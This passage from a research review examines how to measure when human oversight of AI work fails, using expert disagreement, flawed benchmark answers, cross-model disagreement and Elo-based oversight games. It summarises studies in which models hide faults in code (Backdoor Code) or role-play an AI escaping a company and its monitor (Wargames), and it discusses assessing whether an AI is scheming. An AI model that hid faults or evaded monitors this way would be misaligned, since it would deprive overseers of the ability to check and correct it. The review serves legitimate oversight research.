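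A run can also be long because the AI failed repeatedly, which can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. An unusually long run may therefore be a useful warning that the AI was struggling, but it doesn't show that people would miss its mistakes. In a short run, the AI may have made a wrong assumption and never tested it.

The position of the error in a run may matter more than the run's length. The same study examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median first error came 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible after another 67% of the run. A reviewer who looked only at the last few steps would usually see the consequences of the error but not the error itself. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A person reading the record could in principle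 have used that evidence, regardless of the run's length.

These figures are limited evidence about human oversight. Claude, rather than a person, read the records and located the errors. In 37 of the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, Claude placed the origin earlier, though the two labels have slightly different definitions. The researchers also left out seven records of more than 200,000 characters, because neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass. Some agents' runs exceed 20 million tokens, so the study excludes the runs where length would be most likely to make human review fail.

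## Disagreement among experts

Measuring how often experts disagree takes at least two qualified people judging the same output, whereas a computer can count a program's lines. But a team can measure disagreement without knowing the right verdict. The result depends on the output as well as the task, so it can change when a new AI makes different mistakes.

The simplest version is raw disagreement, the share of items on which two experts give different verdicts. If two accountants check the same 100 tax returns and reach different verdicts on 18 of them, their raw disagreement is 18%.

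### From disagreement to accuracy

Under some strong assumptions, raw disagreement reveals how accurate the experts are. Suppose each accountant gives the right verdict with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, so one accountant's mistake on a return doesn't make the other more likely to get it wrong. The verdict is yes or no, so they disagree when exactly one of them is right. Each accountant has a probability of a × (1 − a) of being the only one who is right, and adding the two gives:

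raw disagreement = 2a(1 − a)

| Accuracy of each expert | Raw disagreement |
|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% |

The formula also works backwards:

a = ½ + ½ × √(1 − 2 × raw disagreement)

If two accountants disagree on 18% of tax returns, the formula gives an accuracy of 90%. But they would also disagree on 18% if each were right only 10% of the time, so the formula assumes that experts are right more than half the time. It is also least useful where oversight is worst. As accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, disagreement rises by only two percentage points, and a team would need about 2,500 items with two verdicts each to detect the difference. Unequal skill is also hard to detect from the disagreement rate. An expert who is right 95% of the time and a trainee who is right 60% of the time disagree on 41% of items, almost the same as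 two people who are each right 70% of the time.

When two experts give different verdicts, at least one must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate, whether or not their errors are independent. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) builds a system of logic on this point in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*. One of the paper's examples is MT-Bench, a test in which people compare the answers of two chatbots. Human experts agreed on 80% of the comparisons. If every comparison has a right verdict, the experts were right at most 90% of the time on average.

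Disagreement among experts limits how accurate they can all be, but experts who agree on everything could all be right or all be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this asymmetry to design an alarm for AI graders. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible set of right answers would let every grader meet it. Graders may still fall below the minimum when the alarm stays silent.

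### Errors that experts share

The formula breaks down when experts tend to be wrong about the same items. Take two accountants who each give the wrong verdict on 30 of 100 returns. The more of those mistakes they share, the less they disagree:

| Returns both get wrong | Returns they disagree on | Accuracy the formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 42 | 70% |
| 20 | 20 | 89% |
| 30 | 0 | 100% |

The accountants' true accuracy is 70% in every row. If their mistakes were independent, they would overlap on about nine returns, but accountants who learned from the same textbook may share many more mistakes.

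A whole profession can share an error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled. Physicists widely accepted it and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A poll of physicists in 1880 would have shown little disagreement, which would have looked like a sign of reliable judgement.

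Disagreement is a poor guide to well-hidden errors, even when evaluators' mistakes have no shared cause. When an output is wrong and each evaluator has a miss rate of m, two independent evaluators disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). This probability peaks when half of the evaluators miss the error and falls as more of them miss it. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, 10% of programmers rejected the wrong assertion about repeated list elements, and 75% rejected the one that left out whole numbers. Two programmers picked at random would disagree 18% of the time about the repeated elements and 38% of the time about the whole numbers. A team that sent only the most disputed items to specialists would therefore send the whole-number error before the repeated-element error, which most programmers missed.

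### Agreement by chance

Two accountants who approved 90% of returns at random, without reading them, would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Chance-corrected agreement allows for this. The best-known version is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for as much agreement as chance would produce and negative for less than that.

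A disagreement rate that seems low can look worse after correcting for chance. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, which gave about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If each committee accepts a quarter of submissions, they disagree on 25% of all papers. Chance alone would make them disagree on 37.5%, so kappa is only 0.33.

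The same study provides a large set of expert verdicts. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms, taken from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms independently. They agreed as follows:

| Question about the criticism | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
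| Is it correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it, on three levels? | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Does it have enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The last two columns, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, both correct for chance, but on correctness kappa suggests weak agreement and AC1 suggests nearly perfect agreement. The published figures imply that the scientists called about 89% of the criticisms correct. Kappa treats this as a general tendency to say "correct" and puts chance agreement at 80%. AC1 calculates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "correct" verdicts, which gives 20%. The study relies mainly on AC1 because kappa can be very low when one verdict is much more common than the other, even if raters seldom disagree.

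The low kappa is a useful warning for oversight. The figures imply that of the 908 criticisms with two verdicts, both scientists called 743 correct, they disagreed about 129, and both called only 36 incorrect. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed about 36% of the time. The formula for independent experts would convert their overall disagreement of 14.2% into an accuracy of 92%, but most of their agreement was on criticisms both called correct. Evaluators who look for rare errors in mostly good AI work face the same problem, so they should report how often they agree on rejections as well as overall.

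### Different reasons for disagreeing

Two accountants may disagree about the plumber's van because one of them doesn't know the rule on business expenses. Showing that accountant the rule settles the matter. They may also disagree because the records don't show whether the plumber uses the van at weekends, and each has assumed something different. They then need the missing fact rather than more expertise. Or they may know the rule and the facts but differ in their values, specifically in how cautious to be about a borderline claim. Neither a textbook nor better records would resolve that disagreement.

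Experts can disagree at the same rate because they lack knowledge, because the question is ambiguous, or because their values differ, but these causes affect oversight differently. Lack of knowledge raises the miss rate, and a specialist can lower it. An ambiguous question has no single right verdict until someone clarifies it. When values differ, the miss rate can be defined only against a chosen standard.

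Mental health is a clear case of experts having different values. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses by four AI models to invented messages, written as if from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales and discussing practice cases. Each then rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the severity of possible harm, without knowing which model had written it.

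Their ratings were still unreliable. Jafari and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and they treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where ratings differed from their average by about 0.6 points, and least about ADHD, at 0.46 points. Bad responses probably do the most harm in the cases where the psychiatrists disagreed most.

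The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether responses made the AI's limits clear. The strictest gave 92% of the responses a 2 for this. The most lenient gave 170 responses a 4, and the strictest gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist reported giving high marks only to responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

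Either standard is easy to apply. Once a developer decides that every response must include the reminder, almost anyone can check for it in seconds. Judged by the disagreement rate, this would have been among the hardest things to oversee, but the developer only needed to choose a standard. Jafari and colleagues object to the usual practice of averaging such ratings because the average matches no psychiatrist's view of good care.

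A steady gap between a strict and a lenient rater matters a great deal when someone has to decide whether a response is safe enough to send. It matters less when the aim is only to rank responses, since a team can subtract each rater's average. The study had only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common each view is, and longer training might have brought their ratings closer. On the question of limits, the average deviation was 0.92 points for GPT-5's responses and 0.76 for Grok-4's, so a disagreement rate measured on one model may not hold for another.

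### When the official answer is wrong

Experiments on oversight usually take the ground truth from an expert, who can also be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test (HLE) with 2,500 difficult questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Each question was supposed to have one clear answer that was easy to verify. Reviewers with graduate degrees looked at the questions but didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

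Several groups have since checked the answers to Humanity's Last Exam. The research company FutureHouse used its AI search agent and independent experts to compare the chemistry and biology answers with published research. About 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) adds that the audit covered 321 questions, and that the literature supported about half of the answers while about 20% depended on interpretation.

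The HLE team ran its own checks, in which question authors could reply to reviewers' objections. After two rounds of 300 questions each, with some repairs in between, the team estimated that experts disputed 15.4% of the public answers. On a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions like the one FutureHouse had examined, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single reviewer's objection counted as a dispute.

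The counting rule can matter this much even if the answers are good. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly and independently object to 10% of correct answers. At least one of them will object to 27% of the correct answers, but two or more will object to only 3%. But requiring several objections can hide a real error that only one specialist can see. Phan and colleagues describe cases where only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question. Some questions also draw on contributors' unpublished experiments, so a conflict with the literature doesn't always mean the answer is wrong.

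These percentages are shares of official answers that reviewers rejected, sometimes after discussion, rather than rates of disagreement between two independent experts. It would therefore be a mistake to put 18% into the formula and conclude that experts are right 90% of the time.

HLE kept a question only if leading AI models failed to give the official answer, which probably made wrong official answers more common. About 13,000 questions passed this filter in more than 70,000 attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 proposed questions have a wrong official answer and that AI gets 80% of the other 950 right. The filter keeps the 190 sound questions that are too hard for the AI and all 50 with a wrong official answer, so the share with wrong answers rises from 5% to 21%. If the AI got 95% of the sound questions right, the filter would keep only about 48 of them, and more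 than half of the questions kept would have wrong official answers.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions with teams of experts and help from AI models. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged and revised the question, worked solution or answer in 1,143. They left 689 as uncertain, in some cases because the experts still disagreed. Where the original question or answer had been wrong, AI models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the revision. AI solutions were part of the evidence for the revisions, so some revisions may be biased towards the AI's answers.

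Ansari and colleagues found similar problems in physics tests, even ones written by specialists. On the physics questions in HLE, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists removed 86 of 202 questions as flawed. But they had looked for flaws only in questions the model got wrong on every attempt, so removing questions was bound to raise its score.

The result for CritPt, a collection of research-level physics challenges, is harder to dismiss. The same model scored 32.3% on 70 challenges when graded against the official answers. The physicists worked out their own answers to 56 of them, and the model scored 82.6% against those before they changed any questions. Against the official answers, it could have scored at most about 40% on those 56, even if they included every challenge it had got right. Its score rose to 87.5% after the physicists repaired ambiguous questions,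 for instance by adding a missing assumption, and dropped two.

Agreement is stronger evidence of a correct answer when the answer is a long formula than when it is yes or no. Two people who guess yes or no agree half the time, but a long formula can be wrong in so many ways that two independent mistakes will rarely match. If a physicist and an AI separately derive the same unusual formula, both are probably right, unless they started from the same mistaken assumption.

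Official answers can contain mistakes even when they are carefully prepared. Chandra and colleagues had moderators refine the problems that experts supplied for *TheoPhysEval*, but the experts still found errors in some of their own solutions when they rechecked AI answers marked wrong. As AI gets better at such problems, errors in the official answers will account for a larger share of the AI answers marked wrong.

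Wrong official answers can also make evaluators seem less accurate than they are. Suppose an AI's answers differ from the official ones on 100 problems, and the AI is right on 80 of them. A perfect evaluator would accept those 80 answers, but experimenters who trusted the official answers would calculate a miss rate of 80%, when the true rate is zero. Researchers should therefore have experts re-examine the items where a strong AI disagrees with the official answers before using those answers to measure people's mistakes.

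### Disagreement between AI models

Comparing AI models is much cheaper than comparing experts, and it also works without known answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one language model answer a question and a second model read the answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the researchers could measure how unexpected the answer was to the second model:

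surprise score = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the second model gave to each token of the answer. An answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/50 scores 10. In one example, a model wrote that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 instead of 1941. The second model gave "1942" a low probability, which flagged the mistake.

On a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, a wrong answer had a higher surprise score than a right one in 73% of comparisons, averaged across model pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and using the first model's uncertainty about its own answer gave 59%. The second model didn't have to be much better than the first. When Qwen-7B read answers by OLMo-7B, a model of similar size, the figure was 90%, while OLMo's own uncertainty was no better than guessing.

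The method didn't always help. On trivia questions with a supporting text, Llama-3-8B's surprise score for its own answers gave a better warning than Qwen-7B's score (89% against 77%). All the models had at most eight billion parameters and are now old, so these figures may not apply to current systems. Comparing full answers from two models gives a better warning than the surprise score, according to Gorbett and Jana, but takes at least ten times as much computing.

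Like people, models that make the same error won't disagree about it. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes gave the same wrong value in all ten of its attempts. Different models may also make similar judgments. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, two criticisms of a paper by different AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for criticisms by different human reviewers. Part of that difference comes from the length of the reviews. The AI reviewers could raise at most five points, while people raised about nine on average, and two short lists of main problems are more likely to match. The overlap in valid criticisms suggests that a second AI adds less than a second person, but it doesn't show that AI reviewers miss the same errors.

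Disagreement between models mainly predicts where the AI is wrong, rather than where people will miss the error. It can still help if reviewers spend most of their time on the disputed answers. But errors the models agree on will then get the least attention, and people may also find some of them convincing.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

Experts who disagree about a large question might agree about smaller ones. Several proposals for overseeing advanced AI depend on such agreement. In AI debate, for example, two models argue about a claim until the dispute comes down to one point that a person can judge. Bowkis and colleagues object that such methods assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part. They expect some parts of the tasks that most need help to remain matters of judgement on which experts differ.

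One example is an assessment of whether a new AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Part of the assessment might involve judging the relevance of an experiment on a different model that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. The people who run the experiment can check its code and arithmetic. But deciding how much it reveals about the new AI takes the same kind of judgement as the original question, and a mistake there can undermine every conclusion that depends on it.

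Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a task is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true in safety research. Small disagreements can also add up. If an assessment has ten yes-or-no parts and two independent experts are each right 90% of the time, they will differ on at least one part in 86% of assessments, and each expert will get all ten parts right only 35% of the time. Still, the experts can use their disagreements to find the parts that need more work, which they could not do with a single verdict on the whole assessment.

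Experts can also agree on each piece of evidence and still combine the pieces wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide some evidence that a new AI is safe. Ten independent papers would be much stronger evidence than one, but these may all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could fail. Reviewers who accept the theory would have no reason to disagree about any of the papers.

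## The capability gap between the overseer and the AI

Most of the measures so far describe the task or its output. Another view is that no property of the task can predict oversight failure by itself, because failure depends on how capable the AI is compared with its overseer. A law student may be unable to check a contract that a senior partner could check easily, and a stronger AI may use a fluent argument to hide the kind of mistake that would be obvious in a weaker AI's work.

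Experiments on AI checkers give this view some support. In *Variation in Verification*, the same checker, on the same problems, rejected far fewer of a strong model's wrong solutions than of a weak model's. Zhou and colleagues also found that on problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were better checkers, with a correlation above 0.9. But on hard problems, being a better solver made little difference to checking, so task difficulty still mattered.

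### Ratings from wins and losses

To use the gap as a measure, forecasters need overseers and AIs on one scale. The usual choice is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. It turns a difference in ratings into a chance of winning:

overseer's chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((AI's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

Suppose an AI has a rating of 1,600 and its overseer has 1,200. The difference divided by 400 is 1, so the overseer's chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 10¹), or 9.1%. With a gap of 200 points it would be 24%, and with no gap 50%. Each extra 400 points divides the overseer's odds by ten. The formula is the Rasch model in different units, with the AI's rating in place of the error's difficulty.

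Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every rating changes nothing. A rating also means little for someone who has never competed with the others on the scale, either directly or through shared opponents.

### Oversight as a contest

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applies Elo ratings to oversight by treating it as a game in which one AI model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop or expose it. Each model played both roles against the others and received a separate rating for each role in each game.

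Engels and colleagues then compared these game ratings with each model's general ability. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected the relationship to have three parts:

- Below some level of general ability, a model can't really play the game, and a small improvement doesn't help.
- Above that level, its skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability.
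- Eventually it plays as well as the game allows, and further ability adds nothing. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are.

In the middle part, the slope is the number of game points a model gains for each point of general ability. With a slope of 0.5, a model that gains 200 points of general ability gains 100 game points. An oversight game has two slopes, one for overseers and one for the AIs they oversee. Engels and colleagues found all three parts in a simple counting game, which the models played by writing programs.

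### Four games at the same gap

The four oversight games were:

- Mafia, a party game in which a group tries to work out which member is secretly working against it
- Debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one
- Backdoor Code, in which one model hides a fault in a program and another decides whether the program contains one
- Wargames, a role-play in which one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides the outcome.

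The table's middle columns show how skill in each role changed as general ability rose. The last column gives an estimate of how often oversight would succeed if the AI were 400 general points ahead of the overseer.

| Game | Overseers' skill | Overseen AIs' skill | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rose faster | Rose | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rose | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rose slowly | Rose steeply | 10.0% |
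| Wargames | Rose | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates by extending the fitted lines beyond the observed range and assuming that the lines don't level off. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two models were 400 points apart.

The rates also account for oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, and Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success. As an invented example, suppose both slopes are 1 and the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able AI. One step across a 400-point gap succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, or 58% together, and three equal steps succeed 56% of the time overall. Without the built-in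 advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%, so extra steps help only when the game gives the overseer an advantage.

The estimated success rate for Debate is five times that for Backdoor Code, so the size of the capability gap can't be enough to predict success. But part of the difference comes from the rules, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% success rate is therefore hardly better than guessing and doesn't show that debates are easy to oversee.

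The low figure for Backdoor Code is misleading for a different reason. More able models won more games because more of their hidden faults worked. Within the range of ability tested, overseers were no more likely to miss a working fault when a more able model had written it. Even the strongest attackers won only about half of their games against the weakest overseers.

### The slope as a measure of the task

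If the overseer stays the same, the AI's slope determines how fast oversight gets worse. Suppose that oversight now succeeds half the time on three kinds of task, and that the next AI gains 200 general points:

| AI's slope | Points gained on the task | Success with the next AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 36% |
| 2 | 400 | 9% |

The capability gap predicts oversight failure only when combined with the slopes and the advantage that the task gives to one side. The slope is a property of a kind of task, so task measures are still needed. Completion time might measure how hard a task is now, and the slope would measure how quickly checking it will become harder.

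When the two slopes differ, the same gap in general ability can produce different success rates. Suppose the overseers' slope is 1, the AIs' slope is 1.5, and both sides gain 400 points of general ability. The gap between them stays the same, but the AI gains 600 points on the task while the overseer gains 400, so an oversight success rate of 50% falls to 24%.

To estimate the slopes, researchers have to count how often overseers succeed against several AIs of different ability, but they could then use the slopes to forecast how often overseers would succeed against the next AI. They also have to decide which tasks to group together. Engels and colleagues ran Debate on four sets of questions. Models with greater general ability were better judges on three of them, but on the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions, judging skill hardly changed with general ability.

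### One rating for many skills

A general rating averages over skills that may have little to do with checking. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that its ratings may partly reflect how well a model has learned to please people. A model can also be good at a subject without being good at judging work in it. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), leading AI models marked real students' maths solutions. No model matched the experts' mark exactly more than 38% of the time, while human markers agreed with one another 82% of the time.

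*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked more closely at which gap matters. A stronger model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge worked either alone or with a critic, a role also played by the stronger model. The last column shows how many points the critic added to the judge's score, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions.

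| Stronger model and judge | Problems | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

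The first two pairs have almost the same gap in solving ability, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but the critic helped one judge ten times as much as the other. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judges' miss rates fell by 7 to 10 points. In these pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. In the other two pairs, the critic and the judge were about equally good at spotting wrong solutions. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the first pair's gain was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. But the results suggest measuring the gap in checking ability rather than in general ability.

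Placing people on the scale is even harder. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) asks an AI judge to rate models from 1 to 10, where 3 stands for the average person and 6 for the top 1% of people. But few people are in the top 1% at everything. A tax lawyer might deserve a 6 for checking a tax return and a 2 for checking electrical wiring. Researchers could rate people by having them play an oversight game against the same AIs, but the rating would apply only to that game.

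### People judging stronger models

Several recent experiments had people judge the arguments or advice of more capable AIs, but none of them measured how the miss rate changes with the capability gap. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about a topic such as nuclear fusion was true. One group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, and that group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

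The percentages imply only about 92 people in the first group and 80 in the second, so the nine-point difference in their final scores could be chance. The debate group also started below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of its improvement may be recovery from an unlucky start.

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. It also fell for Claude Sonnet 4, from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is only somewhat weaker than the debaters. People don't fit this pattern well, because they were presumably the furthest behind and still improved. Carro and colleagues treat the explanation as tentative because the experiment didn't vary the capability gap directly and people differ from AI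 judges in many other ways.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) also compared people with AI judges, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People were right 70.1% of the time, AI judges 69.8%, and AI judges instructed to adopt human-like personas 78.5%. A model's general rating wouldn't reflect the effect of such instructions.

The widest range of AIs is in Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*. The researchers had 162 people with medical training answer exam questions, read an analysis by one of eight AI models, and change their answers if they wanted to. The participants were right 45.7% of the time before reading the analysis and 57.5% afterwards. Five of the models show the range:

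| Model | Model's accuracy | People changed from wrong to right | People changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B (one version) | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% |

People generally gained more from the models that were further ahead of them. But this doesn't show that they were better at catching those models' errors, because the last two columns are shares of all answers, and a weaker model gives more wrong answers that could mislead people. Harmful changes were also rare. The percentages imply about two in 82 answers for GPT-5.1 and ten in 152 for Tülu.

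An evaluator can even make better decisions while catching a smaller share of the AI's errors. Recchia and colleagues describe a simple strategy of answering the questions you know and accepting the AI's answers to the rest. In an invented example, an evaluator using this strategy knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the AI correctly answers 60% of those and 60% of the rest. The evaluator is right 76% of the time (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60) and misses 60% of the AI's errors. A later AI correctly answers every question the evaluator knows and 90% of the rest. The evaluator is now right 94% of the time but misses every error, and would score just as well by accepting every answer unread.

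Recchia and colleagues found signs of this strategy in the data from the 2022 sandwiching experiment. On its exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people did best when they sent none.

Even when the capability gap stays the same, people's trust in an AI can depend on how much they learn about its past mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of difficult two-choice questions with an AI that argued for one answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust an assistant that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always right persuaded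 them 38% of the time, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time. An overseer who waits years to learn whether advice was good is in much the same position as the participants without feedback.

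## The measures compared on the same tasks

Nobody has recorded all seven measures on the same pieces of work and then counted the errors people missed. Until someone does, the best substitute is to apply each measure to a few very different tasks and see where the predictions conflict. These are the tasks:

- The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in its first version of 17 million lines of computer-checked code.
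- A short counterexample in mathematics. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power can't be the sum of two, three or four other fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer search that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.
- The small function that merges overlapping classes and has a silent defect.
- A long research report. The nearest thing that anyone has timed is the set of office tasks in OpenAI's GDPval.
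- A derivation in theoretical physics, like those in *TheoPhysEval*.
- The overall judgement that a new AI system is safe to release.

In the table, "hard" means the measure predicts people will struggle to reach the right verdict, and "easy" means it predicts they will manage. A question mark means the entry is a guess because nobody has measured the value. A dash means there is too little information to guess.

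| Measure | Riemann proof | Counter-example | Class-merging function | Research report | Physics derivation | "This AI is safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | hard | hard | easy? | hard | hard | – |
| Generation-verification gap | easy | easy | hard? | easy | hard? | hard? |
| Checking cost | easy | easy | easy | hard? | hard? | hard? |
| Description length of the output | hard | easy | easy | hard | easy? | easy |
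| Expert disagreement | easy? | easy? | easy | – | – | – |
| Perceived difficulty | hard? | hard? | easy | – | hard? | – |
| Capability gap | hard? | – | – | – | hard? | – |
| **What happened** | Right verdict within a day | Anyone with a calculator can confirm it | 11 of 12 people failed to fix the error | Miss rate not measured | Some right answers rejected; miss rate not measured | No ground truth |

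Of the 42 predictions, 25 are guesses or blanks. The row for the capability gap has no measurements because nobody has measured the people and the AIs on one scale for any of these tasks. Two entries for the class-merging function come from the programmers in the experiment, few of whom were experts. These programmers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. If one in twelve sees the defect, two of them picked at random will disagree only about 15% of the time.

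Only the first three tasks have a known result. On all three, completion time predicts the wrong result and the generation-verification gap predicts the right one, though one of the entries for the gap is a guess. This is very weak evidence, because the tasks were chosen because the measures disagree on them. In a random sample of office work, long tasks might well be harder to check than short ones.

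### The sharpest conflicts

The Riemann proof and the physics derivation look alike on completion time, since both are beyond most people and AI has done both. But a program can check every step of the proof, while a person checking the derivation has to redo much of it. If a physicist wrote the derivation in Lean, the language of the proof, a computer could check the steps and people would only have to judge whether the formal statement matched the physics. The completion time of the original problem would stay the same. The output would probably get much longer, so a forecaster who relied on length would expect checking to become harder, even though it had become easier.

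If the table used the function that totals charges and refunds, from the same experiment, instead of the class-merging function, completion time, length and the gap would all give about the same prediction. Yet nine of twelve people fixed the refund defect, while only one of twelve fixed the class-merging defect. Disagreement would wrongly predict that oversight fails more often on the refund function, since two random participants would differ about its defect 38% of the time, compared with 15% for the class-merging one. The results differed because an ordinary test would reveal the refund error but not the class-merging error, and no measure of the task records that.

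The safety judgement can be as short as one sentence, so by description length it is among the easiest things to check. Its completion time may be an afternoon if we count only writing the conclusion, or months if we also count the experiments behind it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example of how hard such a judgement is to check. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and drew conclusions about risk. Anthropic allowed METR to publish those conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Without the redacted evidence, an outside expert can't check the conclusions properly, however skilled they are and however long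 they spend. None of the seven measures accounts for this, because they all assume that the evaluator can see the evidence.

### Matching a measure to its use

A measure may be useless for one purpose but good enough for another. The main purposes are forecasting when humans will no longer be able to check the work in a whole field, choosing which outputs get extra review, and deciding which tasks can supply labels for training.

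A forecaster needs a measure that gives values for work no AI has done yet and shows a trend that can be extended into the future. Equal steps on the measure should also mean equal changes in how well people can check AI's work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, says measures of AI ability should likewise have equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, where each degree adds the same amount of heat. Lewis argues that none of them do.

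Completion time comes closest to what a forecaster needs. It has familiar units, people can estimate it in advance, and METR has published a trend in the length of tasks that AIs can do. But there is no evidence yet that it predicts what people overlook. The effort needed to check work, compared with the effort available, is closer to the definition of oversight failure, but it has no published trend. The capability gap could also work if researchers measured how fast each side's skill rises, but so far they have done this only for AI overseers in games.

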